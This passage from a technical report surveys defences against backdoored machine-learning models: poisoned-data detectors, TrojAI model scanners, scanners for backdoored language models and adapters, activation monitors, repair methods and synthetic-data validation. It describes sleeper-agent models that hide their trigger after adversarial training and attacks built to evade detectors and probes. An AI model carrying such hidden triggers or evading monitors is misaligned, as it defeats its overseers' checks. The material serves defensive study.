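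RPP sets its threshold using a calibration set of 100 samples known to be clean. If engineers choose a 5% error rate, the threshold is near the 5th percentile of those samples' scores. The table compares RPP's results on CIFAR-10 with those of the older methods. Each cell gives the share of poisoned samples caught, then the share of clean samples wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Simple pattern, equal classes | Attack with correct labels (Narcissus), equal classes | Simple pattern, one class 100 times larger than the others |
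|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% / 5.6% | 12.1% / 8.5% | 29.7% / 5.3% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% / 2.8% | 9.3% / 26.7% | 39.2% / 0.4% |
| ABL (learning speed) | 86.4% / 3.9% | 1.8% / 2.8% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| RPP | 98.5% / 5.9% | 96.1% / 19.6% | 100.0% / 9.2% |

Even a class imbalance far smaller than that of driving data can weaken detection. For an attack designed to blend in with clean features, the detection rate of spectral signatures fell from 85.9% with equal classes to 11.7% when one class was twice as large as the others.

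Lin and colleagues call RPP certified because they give it two guarantees. The first limits false alarms. With a 5% error rate and 100 calibration samples, the expected false alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/101, or about 6%. This holds only if the model responds to the calibration samples as it does to the clean samples under inspection. An unlucky choice of 100 samples could raise the rate to about 10%, but the measured rates often exceeded that and reached 24.9% in the comparison with other detectors. This may be because the preliminary model had trained on the inspected samples but not on the calibration samples, so its predictions for the inspected samples were steadier.

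The second claimed guarantee is that RPP will detect any trigger above a calculated size. The published proof shows only that any trigger RPP detects must be at least that large, so larger triggers could still escape detection. The calculation also requires the trigger and the target class, which a defender does not know. Engineers can therefore use it to study a known attack, but not to certify that an unfamiliar dataset is clean.

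RPP works only if the preliminary model has learned the backdoor, and it assumes that the attacker cannot alter the calibration set or the training process. Lin and colleagues tested it against two attacks designed to evade it. In one, the attacker used a fainter trigger and poisoned 10% of the data to compensate. RPP caught 99.7% of the poisoned samples when classes were equal in size, but 46.5% when one class was 200 times larger than the others. In the other, the attacker added noise to some triggered images and labeled them correctly, and the detection rate fell from 90.0% to 59.7%. Lin and colleagues do not claim that RPP would withstand every adaptive attack.

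### False alarms among a million samples

Poison is rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a dataset of a million samples includes 1,000 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 95% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean samples:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 950 | 50 |
| Clean | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The detector flags 10,940 samples, only 8.7% of which are poisoned, and misses another 50 poisoned samples. On a clean dataset it would flag 10,000, so the total is little help in judging whether an attack has taken place. For half of the flagged samples to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

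Engineers could delete every flagged sample, which would remove 1.1% of the data. The 50 poisoned samples left behind might be too few to keep the backdoor working. But the clean samples that a detector flags are unlikely to be a random selection. If it flags 20% of wheelchair users because they look unusual, deleting the flagged samples leaves even fewer examples of an already rare group. Engineers who delete flagged samples should measure coverage again afterwards.

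Human review avoids this loss, but it takes about 180 hours at one minute per sample and works only if reviewers can recognise poisoned samples.

Provenance records can make a weak detector more useful. Suppose 20 annotators each handled 50,000 of the samples, and one of them planted all the poison. The detector would flag about 500 samples from each honest annotator and 1,440 from the attacker, a difference far too large to be chance. With only 250 poisoned samples, the detector would still flag about 735 of the attacker's samples. This comparison fails if the attacker spreads the poison across many accounts, or if one annotator's images are unusual for an innocent reason, such as a night shift.

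### Poison and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can distinguish poison from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged, so every altered picture had a plausible subject and a correct label. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. A dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats could produce the same behaviour without an attacker.

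Some triggers work even on models trained on data that no one has poisoned. A model trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures can mistake another object for a tennis ball if someone adds a small tennis ball to the image. Adding antlers to an image makes a CIFAR-10 model more likely to classify it as a deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on natural backdoors of this kind. The silhouette scores of sets with and without backdoor samples overlapped, and many of the clean sets scored higher.

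*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) later supported this argument by proving that no detector can work against every possible attacker, unless the data can take only a very small number of values. Detection can still succeed in specific cases, the paper adds. A detector's results are therefore meaningful only for the attackers it was designed or tested against.

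Khaddaj and colleagues respond to their own argument by assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one more training sample with that feature changes the model's output on samples that have it. To estimate it, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how each training image affected the predictions for every other image. They then searched for the group of images that most strongly reinforced each other and removed the highest-scoring 10% of the data, or 20% when there was more poison.

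After retraining, the model classified 83–85% of triggered images correctly in all eight attacks the researchers tested, about the same as for ordinary images. With spectral signatures, the figure was 13–31% in three of the attacks, far worse than Tran and colleagues' own results would suggest. But few developers could afford to train 100,000 full-size pedestrian detectors. The assumption can also fail. In one attack with 5% poison, half the dataset already contained enough poisoned images to teach the model the backdoor fully, so adding another had no effect and the trigger appeared weak. The researchers fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead.

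They defend the assumption by pointing out that any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger. This is reasonable for a safety engineer, who should want to find both planted triggers and natural features that act like them. If a detector misses people in yellow helmets, pedestrians are in danger whether an attacker or a coincidence caused the error. Engineers should remove deliberate poison and investigate its source, but if the cause is a coincidence, they should add more pictures of people in yellow helmets. The assumption may fail if an attacker settles for a weaker trigger that works often enough to cause harm.

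The argument also applies only to evidence in the data. If records show that one contractor supplied every image of a cat wearing a hat, engineers have grounds for suspicion that they could not find in the images alone.

### Voting across partitions

Developers can also limit the effect of poisoned samples without finding them. One way is voting by supplier. Levine and Feizi's deep partition aggregation is similar, but it splits the training set into many partitions regardless of who supplied the data and trains one model on each. Each sample is in only one partition, so one poisoned sample can corrupt at most one model.

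Suppose 220 models classify an image crop, and 180 detect a pedestrian while 40 do not. Each corrupted model can move one vote from the majority to the minority, which reduces the lead of 140 by two. After 69 changes the vote is 111 to 109, and after 70 it is tied. The decision therefore tolerates about 70 poisoned samples, wherever they are and whatever the trigger. In a dataset of a million samples, that is 0.007%, far below 0.1%, which would be 1,000 samples.

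The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that a single poisoned sample is enough to corrupt a model. In practice, one image among thousands would rarely create a backdoor, so the vote would probably tolerate more poisoned samples than the guarantee covers.

The main drawback is lower accuracy. Each of the 220 models trains on only about 4,500 samples, so if the dataset has 1,000 pictures of wheelchair users, each model trains on four or five of them. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that the method relies on features common enough to appear in many partitions, whereas good performance often depends on rare ones. With 50 partitions and nine changed labels, Lin and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for only 56.2% of CIFAR-10 test images. This fell to 14.8% when one class was 200 times larger than the others, and both figures are too low for emergency braking.

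### A test against informed attackers

Progress would be a detector that misses little poison at a workable false-alarm rate when attackers know how it works and plant only as much poison as they need. Tests that use more poison than necessary can make detection look too easy, as may have happened in the early tests of activation clustering, or can make the detector fail, as happened on CIFAR-10.

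To run such a test, organisers would give the attackers the detector's code and let them adapt their attacks to it. For each attack, the organisers would find the smallest number of poisoned samples that makes the backdoor work when none are removed. They would then run the detector on datasets containing that many poisoned samples, and on clean datasets for comparison. The datasets should be as unbalanced as real driving data.

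Suppose an attack needs at least 250 poisoned samples in a dataset of a million. A reasonable target is for the detector to miss at most 10% of the poisoned samples in every attack and flag at most 0.1% of clean ones. It would then flag about 1,225 samples, including 225 poisoned ones, which a reviewer could check in about 20 hours. Organisers should also remove the flagged samples and retrain the model to confirm that the trigger no longer works. Attackers could respond by planting more than the minimum, so some of the datasets should contain more poisoned samples. On those datasets, the detector should be judged by whether the backdoor survives retraining.

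RPP's lowest false-alarm rate on balanced CIFAR-10 was 3.2%, more than 30 times this target. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more poison. It would also need more trusted data. With 100 calibration samples, RPP cannot guarantee an expected false-alarm rate below about 1%. Guaranteeing 0.1% takes about 1,000 samples that engineers are sure nobody has altered.

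## Finding backdoors in a trained model

A manufacturer that builds its pedestrian detector on a downloaded network, without receiving the images used to train it, cannot use dataset filters on those images. The manufacturer has to look for a backdoor in the network's weights (its trained parameters) or its behavior.

The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started in 2020. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that the programme concentrated on finished models for this reason.

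### Reconstructing the trigger

To make a normal traffic-sign classifier answer "stop" for every picture, someone has to change a large part of each picture. In a backdoored classifier, a small sticker is enough. Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, searches for shortcuts of this kind. Neural Cleanse, an early method, works as follows:

1. The engineer collects some clean images and chooses a class t.
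2. Software pastes the same pattern p onto every image x through a mask m, which is 1 where the pattern covers the image and 0 elsewhere: x′ = (1 − m)x + mp.
3. It adjusts m and p step by step to minimise error(x′, t) + λ × size(m). The first term falls as the network becomes more likely to answer t, and the second keeps the pattern small.
4. It repeats the search for every class and compares the masks.

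If 42 classes each need a mask of about 500 pixels and the 43rd needs only 20, the 43rd is probably the attacker's target, and its mask shows roughly what the trigger looks like.

The search is slow because it runs once for every class. K-Arm, a method from the TrojAI teams, concentrates on whichever class looks most promising so far, and cut scanning time by 62–99%. Object detectors are harder to scan because the software must also choose which object to attack and where to put the patch. Several existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per detector, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising boxes early and considering only polygon-shaped patches. On 594 object detectors, its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

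A patch can fool even a clean detector more than half the time, while ODSCAN's reconstructions of real triggers often work only 50–70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also uses the detector's confidence in its wrong answer to tell backdoors from ordinary weaknesses. Another method, Ex-Ray, dismisses a patch if it only swaps features that really distinguish the two classes. A safety engineer should still record the dismissed patches, as with natural triggers in a dataset.

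Trigger reconstruction assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. This assumption fails when the trigger is a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, seen from many angles. Attackers can also make the search for a trigger fail. One TrojAI team built an attack called GRASP that smooths the network's response around the trigger, which removes the gradient that the search follows.

### Reading the weights

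Weight analysis checks a model's weights for signs of a backdoor, so it needs no images. Engineers train many clean and backdoored models, summarise each one's weights with statistics such as the mean, the spread and the singular values, and train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. Scanning a new model then takes little compute. One useful sign is that the last-layer weights leading to the attacker's class tend to add up to more than those leading to other classes, because the model has to assign any input with the trigger to that class.

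The order of neurons in a network is arbitrary, so two networks can behave identically but have their weights in different places. This makes it harder to find backdoors by comparing weights. Sorting the weights first raised one method's AUC, measured over whole models, from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers trained from scratch. But sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 on street-sign classifiers of one architecture. These were fine-tuned from a common starting network, so their neurons already lined up. Larger networks also have more spare capacity in which to spread a backdoor thinly, and detection became less accurate as the models grew.

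### What TrojAI measured

The programme's evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Most were image classifiers or models for language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. Only 918 were object detectors and 194 were large language models. Research teams received some labelled models to practise on, then submitted software that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran offline on hidden models. A further hidden set showed whether teams had tuned their software to the first one through repeated submissions.

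The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in selected rounds. A dash means they give no figure.

| Round | Models | Trigger reconstruction and related methods | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 0.91 | – |
| March 2021 | Sentiment classifiers | 0.95 | – |
| August 2022 | Object detectors, one dataset | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Street-sign classifiers | 0.86 | 0.99 |
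| February 2023 | Object detectors, several datasets | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| July 2023 | Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Network-traffic classifiers | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 | – |

For a pedestrian detector, the two object-detection rounds are the most relevant. The weight-analysis method scored 0.96 on detectors trained on one dataset, but only 0.52, no better than guessing, when the datasets and architectures varied. Trigger reconstruction performed much better under that variation.

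The perfect score on language models is limited evidence of accuracy because the round had only 12 hidden models. If six were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence.

The teams had developed most of these detectors using models like the ones in the test. To test detectors on unfamiliar models, the evaluators took those from three image-classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. One team's detector did well in its own round and poorly in the other two. Another team's later detectors transferred more widely, so developing detectors on varied models seems to help. Every team had to do substantial new work to move between images and language.

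Detectors can also struggle with backdoors that work only some of the time. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor, for example, succeeded in about half of attempts. On question-answering models with unreliable backdoors, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. But when the evaluators tested the four best language-model detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, the results varied widely and the worst fell to roughly chance.

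### Ranking is easier than giving a probability

TrojAI initially scored detectors by cross-entropy. A detector reports a probability p that a model has a backdoor, and its penalty is −ln p if the model has one and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. A detector that reports 50% for every model averages 0.69, and the early target was half that, about 0.35. A detector that always assigns 99% probability to its answer and is wrong one time in ten averages 0.47, so it misses the target despite being 90% accurate.

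Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, partly by trimming the extreme ones. The programme later changed its main score to AUC, which depends only on the ranking. The change was fair to the researchers, but AUC doesn't show buyers whether a detector's probabilities are reliable. On the network-traffic classifiers, a weight-analysis method had an AUC of 0.72 and a cross-entropy of 0.97. It ranked models better than chance, but its probabilities were less accurate than assuming 50% for every model.

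As with poisoned samples, a flag is weaker evidence when backdoors are rare. If a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, a flagged model has a 90% chance of containing a backdoor when half the models are backdoored, as in TrojAI. The chance falls to about 8% when only one downloaded model in a hundred is backdoored.

### Mystery shopping

Some buyers know more than TrojAI assumed, such as a carmaker that supplies the images and training recipe when it pays a cloud service to train its network. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a consumer-protection authority pose as such a customer.

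The authority trains a pool of fewer than 30 models, some clean and some deliberately backdoored. It scores the provider's model by its median distance from the clean models, and picks the distance threshold that best separates the clean and backdoored models in the pool. Earlier methods that learned to classify whole models needed pools of more than 1,000.

Defining the distance between models is the difficult part, because clean models trained from different random starting points also differ. In the most reliable version, the authority asks the provider to use adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. The authority then compares the models' outputs on artificial images generated to be as unlike the clean data as possible. With these settings, the method often separated clean and backdoored models completely. It was designed for semantic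 backdoors, which are triggered by an unusual but natural kind of image and have no fixed pattern to reconstruct.

Berta and colleagues tested their method only on image classifiers, and it cannot be used on a downloaded model whose training data are secret. It also tests only the model that the provider trained for the authority, so a provider that recognised the authority posing as a customer could train that model without a backdoor.

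### Scanners for language models

Reconstructing a language model's backdoor trigger requires searching through combinations of words, which is impractical for long phrases. BAIT, which won both TrojAI rounds for detecting backdoors in language models, searches for the attacker's output instead. It tries each word in the vocabulary as the start of a response and checks whether the model continues with the same sentence regardless of the prompt. Its average AUC over 125 models was 0.98.

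Microsoft released a different scanner in February 2026. It prompts the model with the special markers from its chat format, which can make a backdoored model repeat fragments of the poisoned training examples, often including the trigger. The scanner then tests whether the model's attention fixes on each recurring fragment regardless of the rest of the prompt, and whether the fragment makes the output almost certain. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger often activate the backdoor too.

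According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Because so few clean models were tested, this result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. Microsoft acknowledges that backdoors with varied outputs are harder to detect, and has not tried the scanner on models that process images. BAIT also has difficulty with varied outputs, since it looks for one repeated sentence.

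Other scanners find only hints of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that turns hostile when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. These phrases would narrow an analyst's search, but the analyst would still have to find the trigger.

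Many developers download only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that customises a language model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted backdoors in adapters that screen prompts for attacks. The poisoned adapters would classify any prompt as harmless if it cited a certain internet standard, or "RFC". Lelle then probed 34 clean and poisoned adapters with a set of test phrases, measuring how often the phrases changed the verdict and whether one phrase stood out. When the phrases included something close to the trigger, the test separated the two groups perfectly. When they didn't, it caught 83–87% of the poisoned adapters, still with no false alarms.

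A test of the weights, which doesn't require running the model, also separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly. But its AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.65 when Lelle moved from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one, where the random starting point affected the weights more than the poisoning did. The behavioural test still worked on the larger model with the same threshold, but it depends on which phrases the defender tries. Adapters poisoned with one RFC citation reacted to nearly any other RFC, but seldom to similar citations of other standards, so a few generic examples cannot cover the possible triggers. With a different trigger made of common words, one of the test's two measures failed entirely.

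### Watching the model in use

A developer who finds nothing before release can still monitor the network's internal activity and intervene when a trigger appears. The simplest monitor is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes one layer's output as its input. Reese and colleagues trained probes on TrojAI language models, and the probes had a median AUC of 0.993. They did better when the attacker had trained the response to follow the trigger immediately (0.998 on average) than when the response could come anywhere after the trigger (0.865). However, the evaluators needed examples of the trigger to train these probes.

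In earlier work on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave on a cue, probes trained on generic contrasts detected imminent misbehaviour with a reported AUC above 0.99. It is unclear how far this result extends to other backdoors. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), nine Latin tokens made a model switch from English to French. Probes for language kept indicating English through most of the network because the trigger signal travelled in a direction they did not measure. A monitor that looks for the behaviour the attacker wants can therefore miss the signal that triggers it.

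### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in principle. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. An attacker can add a check to any model so that it gives the attacker's answer when the input contains a valid signature and behaves normally otherwise. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference.

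Someone who can read the weights might notice the added check. The second result covers that case, but only for certain algorithms, which draw some of the model's features at random and train the rest. An attacker who uses the prescribed algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers can plant a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data. Mystery shopping faces the same difficulty, because a provider that appears honest can still choose the random numbers. The customer could reduce the difficulty by choosing them instead, though Berta and colleagues doubt that providers can reproduce a training run exactly.

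Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can forge signatures efficiently. Neither proves that backdoors in ordinary deep networks are undetectable to someone who can read the weights. Both also assume that the attacker controls training. A labelling contractor who leaves out boxes cannot install a signature check, and a backdoor created by poisoned data usually also responds to inputs that are close to the trigger, which a detector can look for. Attacking a car would be harder still, because a signature hidden in exact pixel values would probably not survive being printed on a shirt and photographed in the rain.

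Backdoor detectors are useful against attackers with limited access. If the supplier controlled the whole training run, a clean scan is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, so the choice of supplier matters more than the scan.

### Repairing a suspect model

TrojAI turned to repairing models in its later years, partly because discarding an expensive model on suspicion is wasteful, and partly because work by Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that repair could succeed where detection might not. Repair does not require finding the trigger, but it can damage models that had no backdoor.

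The programme's fidelity score accounts for both effects:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before).

If repair cuts attack success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. For a clean model, the first factor is 1.

The oldest repairs are fine-tuning on clean data and pruning, which deletes neurons the backdoor seems to depend on. The experiments on poisoned data showed that backdoors can survive clean training. In TrojAI's image round, pruning scored 0.52 and left clean models with an accuracy of only 51%. A method that corrects the network's internal activity as each image arrives scored at least 0.94, but it had the advantage of being trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of which had known backdoors of a similar kind. When its reference images came from a different domain, attack success rose from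 18% to 29%.

Results on language models were much worse. The best entry scored 0.52 and left attack success at 66%. The published averages imply that nine of the 21 hidden models were clean, so a method that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. Another entry cut attack success to 40.5%, but the repaired models answered only 25% of multiple-choice knowledge questions correctly, no better than guessing.

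Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Kill it with FIRE* that blocking suspicious inputs is not enough in safety-critical systems, because a car cannot ignore a road sign that has a sticker on it. They run images with and without the trigger through the network, average the difference in activations at one layer, and subtract it at that layer when processing later inputs. With known triggers, this brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of normal in more than half of their tests. The worst result was 84.1%, against a normal 97.5%. The right layer depended on the attack, and the method needs either triggered samples or a reconstructed trigger.

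More recent repairs need less knowledge. The Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026) describes three for language models. One finds and removes the directions in an adapter's weights that carry the backdoor, and it cut attack success from nearly 100% to under 10%. Another adds separate blocks during training and steers any backdoor into one of them, so that developers can switch that block off before release. This helps companies that train on doubtful data, but not those that download a finished model.

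The third method assumes that the developer has neither the trigger nor a clean copy. The developer plants different new backdoors in copies of the suspect model and checks which internal components change every time. They suppress those components in the original, then train it briefly on ordinary tasks to restore its quality. This works only if the unknown backdoor uses the same components as the ones the developer planted.

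### Removal or concealment

A model that appears to be repaired may still contain the backdoor. In the sleeper-agent research, training on adversarial prompts sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on inputs that merely resembled the trigger but still misbehaved on the trigger itself. A developer who tested only the similar inputs would have concluded that the repair had worked.

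*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful responses, wherever they appeared in the prompt. Tests of a repair method therefore have to include altered versions of the trigger and unrelated substitutes as well as the exact trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used internal features to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the response. Deleting a feature that did not control the response could stop a monitor from detecting the trigger while leaving the behaviour intact. Deleting certain features in the residual stream, which carries information between layers, did suppress the behaviour.

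A stricter check is to try to restore the backdoor by training the repaired model and a clean one on a handful of triggered examples. If the repaired model learns the behaviour from five examples and the clean one needs 25, the repair probably left traces of the backdoor. This test requires knowing the trigger, so it can show whether a repair method works on test models but cannot show that a model is free of an unknown backdoor. When the trigger is unknown, developers can plant a few backdoors of their own before the repair and check that it removes them, which gives indirect evidence about whether it also removed the unknown one.

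### A sealed test on unfamiliar models

Backdoor detection would be progressing if detectors performed well on held-out models whose architectures and attacks their designers had never seen. A detector should report the probability that each model contains a backdoor, and its false-alarm rate on clean models should be known.

By the zero-failure rule, a suitable test needs at least 299 clean models to show a false-alarm rate below 1%. The evaluation of Microsoft's scanner used only 13. The test would also include at least as many backdoored models as clean ones, including some with unreliable triggers and some whose makers had studied the detector's code, as the designers of GRASP studied trigger reconstruction. To pass, a detector would have to catch 90% of each kind of attack. Its cross-entropy should also stay below TrojAI's early target of 0.345 on every architecture, because a good average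 could hide a failure like the one on varied object detectors.

The organisers should state what share of the models have backdoors, so that buyers can adjust the probabilities to their own situation. They should also start from many different base networks, because a hundred detectors fine-tuned from the same one resemble each other and may all pass or fail together. Using many base networks takes a lot of computation for large language models. Adapters are an easier place to start, since Lelle trained dozens of them on a single computer.

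## Validating synthetic training data

A dataset screened for poisoned data and label errors can still lack cases that nobody has filmed, such as a child running in front of a fast car. Engineers can fill such gaps with synthetic images, but they then have to show that these images help the detector recognize real people.

### Rendered, edited and generated images

A simulator or game engine can render a scene from three-dimensional models, as SMIRK's did. Software can also edit a real image, for example by pasting in a pedestrian or turning day into night. A generative model, which is a network trained on real images, can produce new ones from a prompt or a sketch. The table lists typical faults.

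| | Rendered scene | Edited real image | Generated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The same few human figures and clean surfaces recur | Cut edges, missing shadows | Convincing at a glance, with merged limbs |
| Sensor physics | Includes only the glare and blur that someone programmed | Real camera noise, except on the pasted part | Imitates glare without calculating the path of light |
| Labels | Exact for the scene, but may include people the camera cannot see | Exact for pasted objects | Usually need a person or another model to add them |
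| What occurs together | Whatever the scene's author chose | Real backgrounds, sometimes in absurd combinations | Repeats the habits of the generator's own training data |

Labels generated by a renderer can still be wrong. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of airport runways, uses three sources of satellite imagery and two flight simulators. The same coordinates fell in slightly different places in each source, and an error of a few metres at a runway corner made a label unusable, so the team measured the corners separately for every source. They also discarded images taken from below ground or with badly degraded runway markings. Of roughly 30,000 images planned per source, about 18,000 remained for Bing Maps and 26,000 for Microsoft Flight Simulator.

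*Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (Zhu, Lin and Wu, 2026) takes its bounding boxes from a rendered map that gives each class of object its own colour. The script treats each connected patch of colour as one object, so two overlapping pedestrians would probably get a single box.

### Why realism is a poor guide

A realistic image can be poor training data because it repeats a case the detector already handles or contains a misleading clue. If every generated image of a wheelchair user shows them on a sunny pavement, the detector may learn to rely on the pavement to recognise wheelchair users.

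Unrealistic images can be useful if they stop a network from relying on irrelevant features. In domain randomisation, engineers give rendered objects random colours, textures and lighting, so that shape is the only dependable clue. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) compared such images with half-realistic ones. The half-realistic images mainly improved results on the ordinary test set, while the random images mainly improved results on unfamiliar data. The second improvement is arguably more valuable for a car that will drive on unfamiliar streets.

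People also overrate images that look right. *Simultaneous Dual-View Mammogram Synthesis Using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2026) reports that a non-expert inspected 500 generated pairs of mammograms, each showing two views of a breast, and judged 94% anatomically consistent. But when the researchers measured how much the outlines in the two views overlapped, the generated pairs differed clearly from 2,500 real ones.

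### Impossible samples

The cheapest check is to count samples that break a known rule. Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fidelity*, describe a toolkit from the US Food and Drug Administration that does this for medical images. With N samples and K rules,

violation rate = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ I(sᵢ, cₖ),

where I is 1 if sample sᵢ breaks rule cₖ and 0 otherwise. Rules for the pedestrian detector might be that feet touch the ground and shadows point away from the sun. If 30 images in 1,000 break the first rule, 20 break the second and 10 of these break both, the rate is 4%.

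The toolkit can also take its limits from real data, counting a violation when a synthetic value falls outside the range seen in patients. In synthetic tissue images, individual features fell outside these limits in roughly 1–5% of cases. Such limits risk rejecting valid but rare cases. If a team's recordings include no one under 1.4 metres tall, a height limit based on them would reject every synthetic wheelchair user and small child, the people the images were made to represent. Rules based on physics or anatomy avoid this problem if the people writing them account for unusual bodies.

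### Distances between datasets

Engineers can also compare the synthetic dataset with the real one as a whole. They pass both through the same network and compare the two clouds of embeddings. The best-known measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), uses the average μ of each cloud and its covariance Σ, which describes how far the cloud spreads in each direction:

FID = |μᵣ − μₛ|² + trace(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^½),

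with r for real and s for synthetic. For a single feature with standard deviation σ, this reduces to (μᵣ − μₛ)² + (σᵣ − σₛ)², and lower is better.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better, can give a better score to a synthetic dataset that omits a rare group than to one that includes it. Suppose FID is calculated on a single image feature. The 99% of real pedestrians who don't use wheelchairs average 0 on this feature and the 1% who do average 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A synthetic dataset that matches the first group but has no wheelchair users scores about 0.003. A dataset that has the right share of wheelchair users but is slightly too bright, which shifts every value by 0.1, scores 0.01.

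A measure that catches one omission in synthetic data might overlook another. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that nobody generally knows which properties of the source data a common generative model has preserved. A team can test whether the synthetic data matches the source on a list of statistics, but the two may still differ on statistics the team didn't test.

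Statisticians are developing tests of synthetic data for particular medical uses. A 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) combines statistics with computational topology, the study of shape features such as connected regions and holes. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026), the researchers used this method to compare synthetic mammograms with real patient data at different radiation doses. The method is intended for trials of new imaging devices, where synthetic patients could replace some human ones. Yulia Gel, one of the developers, wants such trials "to reach the same conclusions we would get with real people".

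Topology is a sensible choice for mammograms because it describes structure instead of individual pixels. For example, *Topological Conditioning for Mammography Models via a Stable Wavelet-Persistence Vectorization* (Fanning and Aktas, 2025) summarises the structures that persist as the brightness threshold changes. But the news report gives no error rates for the PNAS method, and testing a device is a different use from training a model. Synthetic images can closely match patient images and still add nothing new to a detector's training. A statistical test may also find no difference because it used too few images.

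### Separate scores for realism and variety

FID combines two faults that need different remedies: images unlike anything real, and real cases that the generator never produces. To separate them, engineers draw a ball around each embedding that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the same dataset. Then

realism = share of synthetic samples that lie inside at least one real ball,

variety = share of real samples that lie inside at least one synthetic ball.

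Researchers usually call the realism of synthetic images precision and their variety recall. A generator that drew the same convincing adult every time would have 100% precision and close to 0% recall. If wheelchair users make up 1% of pedestrians, leaving them out can lower overall recall by only one percentage point, so engineers should calculate recall for each group. That requires some real images of the group, which engineers may not have.

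Kahaki and colleagues measure variety more crudely. They plot the synthetic and real images in two dimensions, draw the tightest convex outline around each set, and divide the area the outlines share by the total area they cover. When they compared synthetic images with real American mammograms, images from a generator trained on data from Swedish patients scored 0.76, and those from another type of generator trained on data from Vietnamese patients scored 0.41. This method can miss a gap in the middle of a set because the outline encloses it.

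### Copies of the training images

A generator can get high realism scores by reproducing its training images. Copies add no variety, and they leak test data into the training set if the generator trained on images from the test set.

Engineers can test whether a generator is copying its training images by using, for example, 5,000 of those images and 5,000 comparable real ones that it was not trained on. For each synthetic image, they find the nearest real image. If the generator is not copying, about half of these nearest images should come from each set. If 900 out of 1,000 come from the training images, it is probably copying. Looking only for identical files would miss a copy with a different background colour.

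*Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) reports a related check for leakage in face images used to recognise rare disorders. The researchers compared 1,727 synthetic images with 558 real evaluation images. The closest pair had a similarity of 0.851, where 1 is the maximum. Real training images of other patients scored as high as 0.898, so the synthetic images showed no sign of leakage by this measure.

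### Training with and without the synthetic data

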